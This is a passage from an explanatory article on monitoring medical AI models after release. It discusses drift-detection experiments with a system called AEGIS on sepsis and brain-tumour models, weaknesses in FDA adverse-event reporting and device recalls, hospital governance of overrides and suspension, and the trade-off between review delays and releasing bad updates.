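Some of these decisions also depended on very few patients. The fixed set included about 360 sepsis cases if sepsis was as common there as in the first training set. The 2.1-point decline that sent version 7 to review would then amount to seven or eight patients. When the team resampled the patients at random, AEGIS reached the same decision only 59% of the time. The team recommends confidence intervals for real use, at least with small samples.

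Rejecting a model leaves the data that degraded it in the training pool. In this experiment, every batch was added to the pool whether or not the model was approved, so after version 10 the corrupted records made up 51% of the pool, and the next candidate would have learned from them too. A rollback procedure therefore has to cover the training data, and a person has to decide which records to discard.

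Most of these tests show only that the software follows its own rules, as the team acknowledge. A more realistic test compared batches of patients from two real hospitals. AEGIS detected the difference every time with batches of 500 patients but only 11% of the time with batches of 200, and it raised no false alarms. AEGIS looks for changes in the inputs, so it would miss most concept drift. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay, including its length, so it could not have warned anyone in time.

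### When fixed and recent tests disagree

A second experiment used real differences between patients. A network outlined brain tumours on scans, and AEGIS scored the overlap with experts' outlines on a fixed set of 200 patients who had already had treatment. The score rose to 0.726 for version 6 as training data from similar patients accumulated. The team then began adding scans taken before surgery to the training data. After the first 200 of these, version 7 scored 0.742, but versions 8 to 12, trained with more of them, scored only between 0.698 and 0.723. AEGIS rejected all five because each was worse than version 7.

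Over the same period, scores on the incoming scans rose from 0.892 for version 7 to 0.931 for version 11. The later versions may have been better for patients awaiting surgery, but the batches differed, so the rise doesn't prove it. Testing on a fixed set helps prevent losses for the kinds of patients in that set. Accepting a small loss for them in return for a gain for others is a medical judgment, and a hospital might do better to run two models.

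AEGIS allowed no decline in this experiment. The team also tested a rule that tolerated a fall of 0.019 from the last approved version. That rule would have approved all five rejected versions, because each approval lowered the standard for the next. The final version would have been 0.044 worse than version 7, more than twice the tolerated fall. This is an example of bio-creep with real scans, and it supports comparing every candidate with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

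Both experiments replayed stored data, so neither included a silent run or a rollback. Afdideh and colleagues stress that their thresholds are only illustrative and that nobody has evaluated AEGIS in a clinic.

### Who checks a model after its release

Existing safety reporting is poorly suited to detecting gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic's team of 943 reports in the FDA's adverse event database, covering 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Hospitals report events, such as an injury or a malfunction, but drift doesn't count as one, so a model could lose accuracy for years without anyone filing a report.

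Recalls show that serious faults reach hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. This supports close monitoring soon after release, though the figure may partly reflect how new many of the devices were.

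Some hospitals have set up their own oversight. At Duke Health, a committee reviews models at set stages, but its framework doesn't specify automatic performance measures, according to Afdideh and colleagues. A committee that meets periodically can judge whether an update makes medical sense, but it will be slow to notice a fault that begins just after a meeting.

In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals, so the contract is mainly a sign that the FDA still needs a better method. ECRI has also extended its device-problem reporting network to cover AI and has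 begun to receive reports.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. They need to establish who can override the model for one patient, who can suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to switch back on. Software could handle part of the suspension, since suspending a model returns patients to ordinary care. Deciding when to switch it back on requires a person who understands why the model failed.

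Human approval can also be an empty formality. Schabacker gives the example of a clinician who must look at every X-ray an AI has read. A quick glance satisfies the rule, but the hospital doesn't know how many serious errors such glances catch. The same applies to approving updates. A reviewer who saw only a summary score would probably have approved version 9 of the sepsis model.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad release

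Regulatory delays can harm patients too. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from reaching patients.

Whether faster release is worth the risk depends largely on how quickly staff can detect a bad update from patient outcomes. Suppose human review takes eight weeks, and a good update would find five more sick patients a week than the outdated model. Waiting for review would then mean missing 40 patients whom the update would have found. If a bad update would miss 20 more patients a week than the outdated model, and staff need six weeks of outcomes to notice, releasing it without review would mean missing 120 more patients. If reviewers catch every bad update, automatic release does less harm only when fewer than one update in four is bad.

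If the error takes six months to show up in outcomes, the bad update leads to 520 missed patients, and automatic release is better only when fewer than one in 14 updates is bad. Reviewers miss some bad updates, so these figures overstate the benefit of review. But few makers could show that their rate of bad updates is that low, because few models have had even 14 updates.

Releasing an update at one hospital first limits the harm if the update is bad. If a bad update causes 120 missed patients at one hospital over six weeks, releasing it to a vendor's 100 similar customers at once would cause 12,000. A staged release also produces evidence from real use, but the other 99 hospitals have to wait six weeks even for a good update. The evidence is less useful if the first hospital is not typical. The second Epic sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a successful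 first release at one would have been little help in choosing settings for the other.
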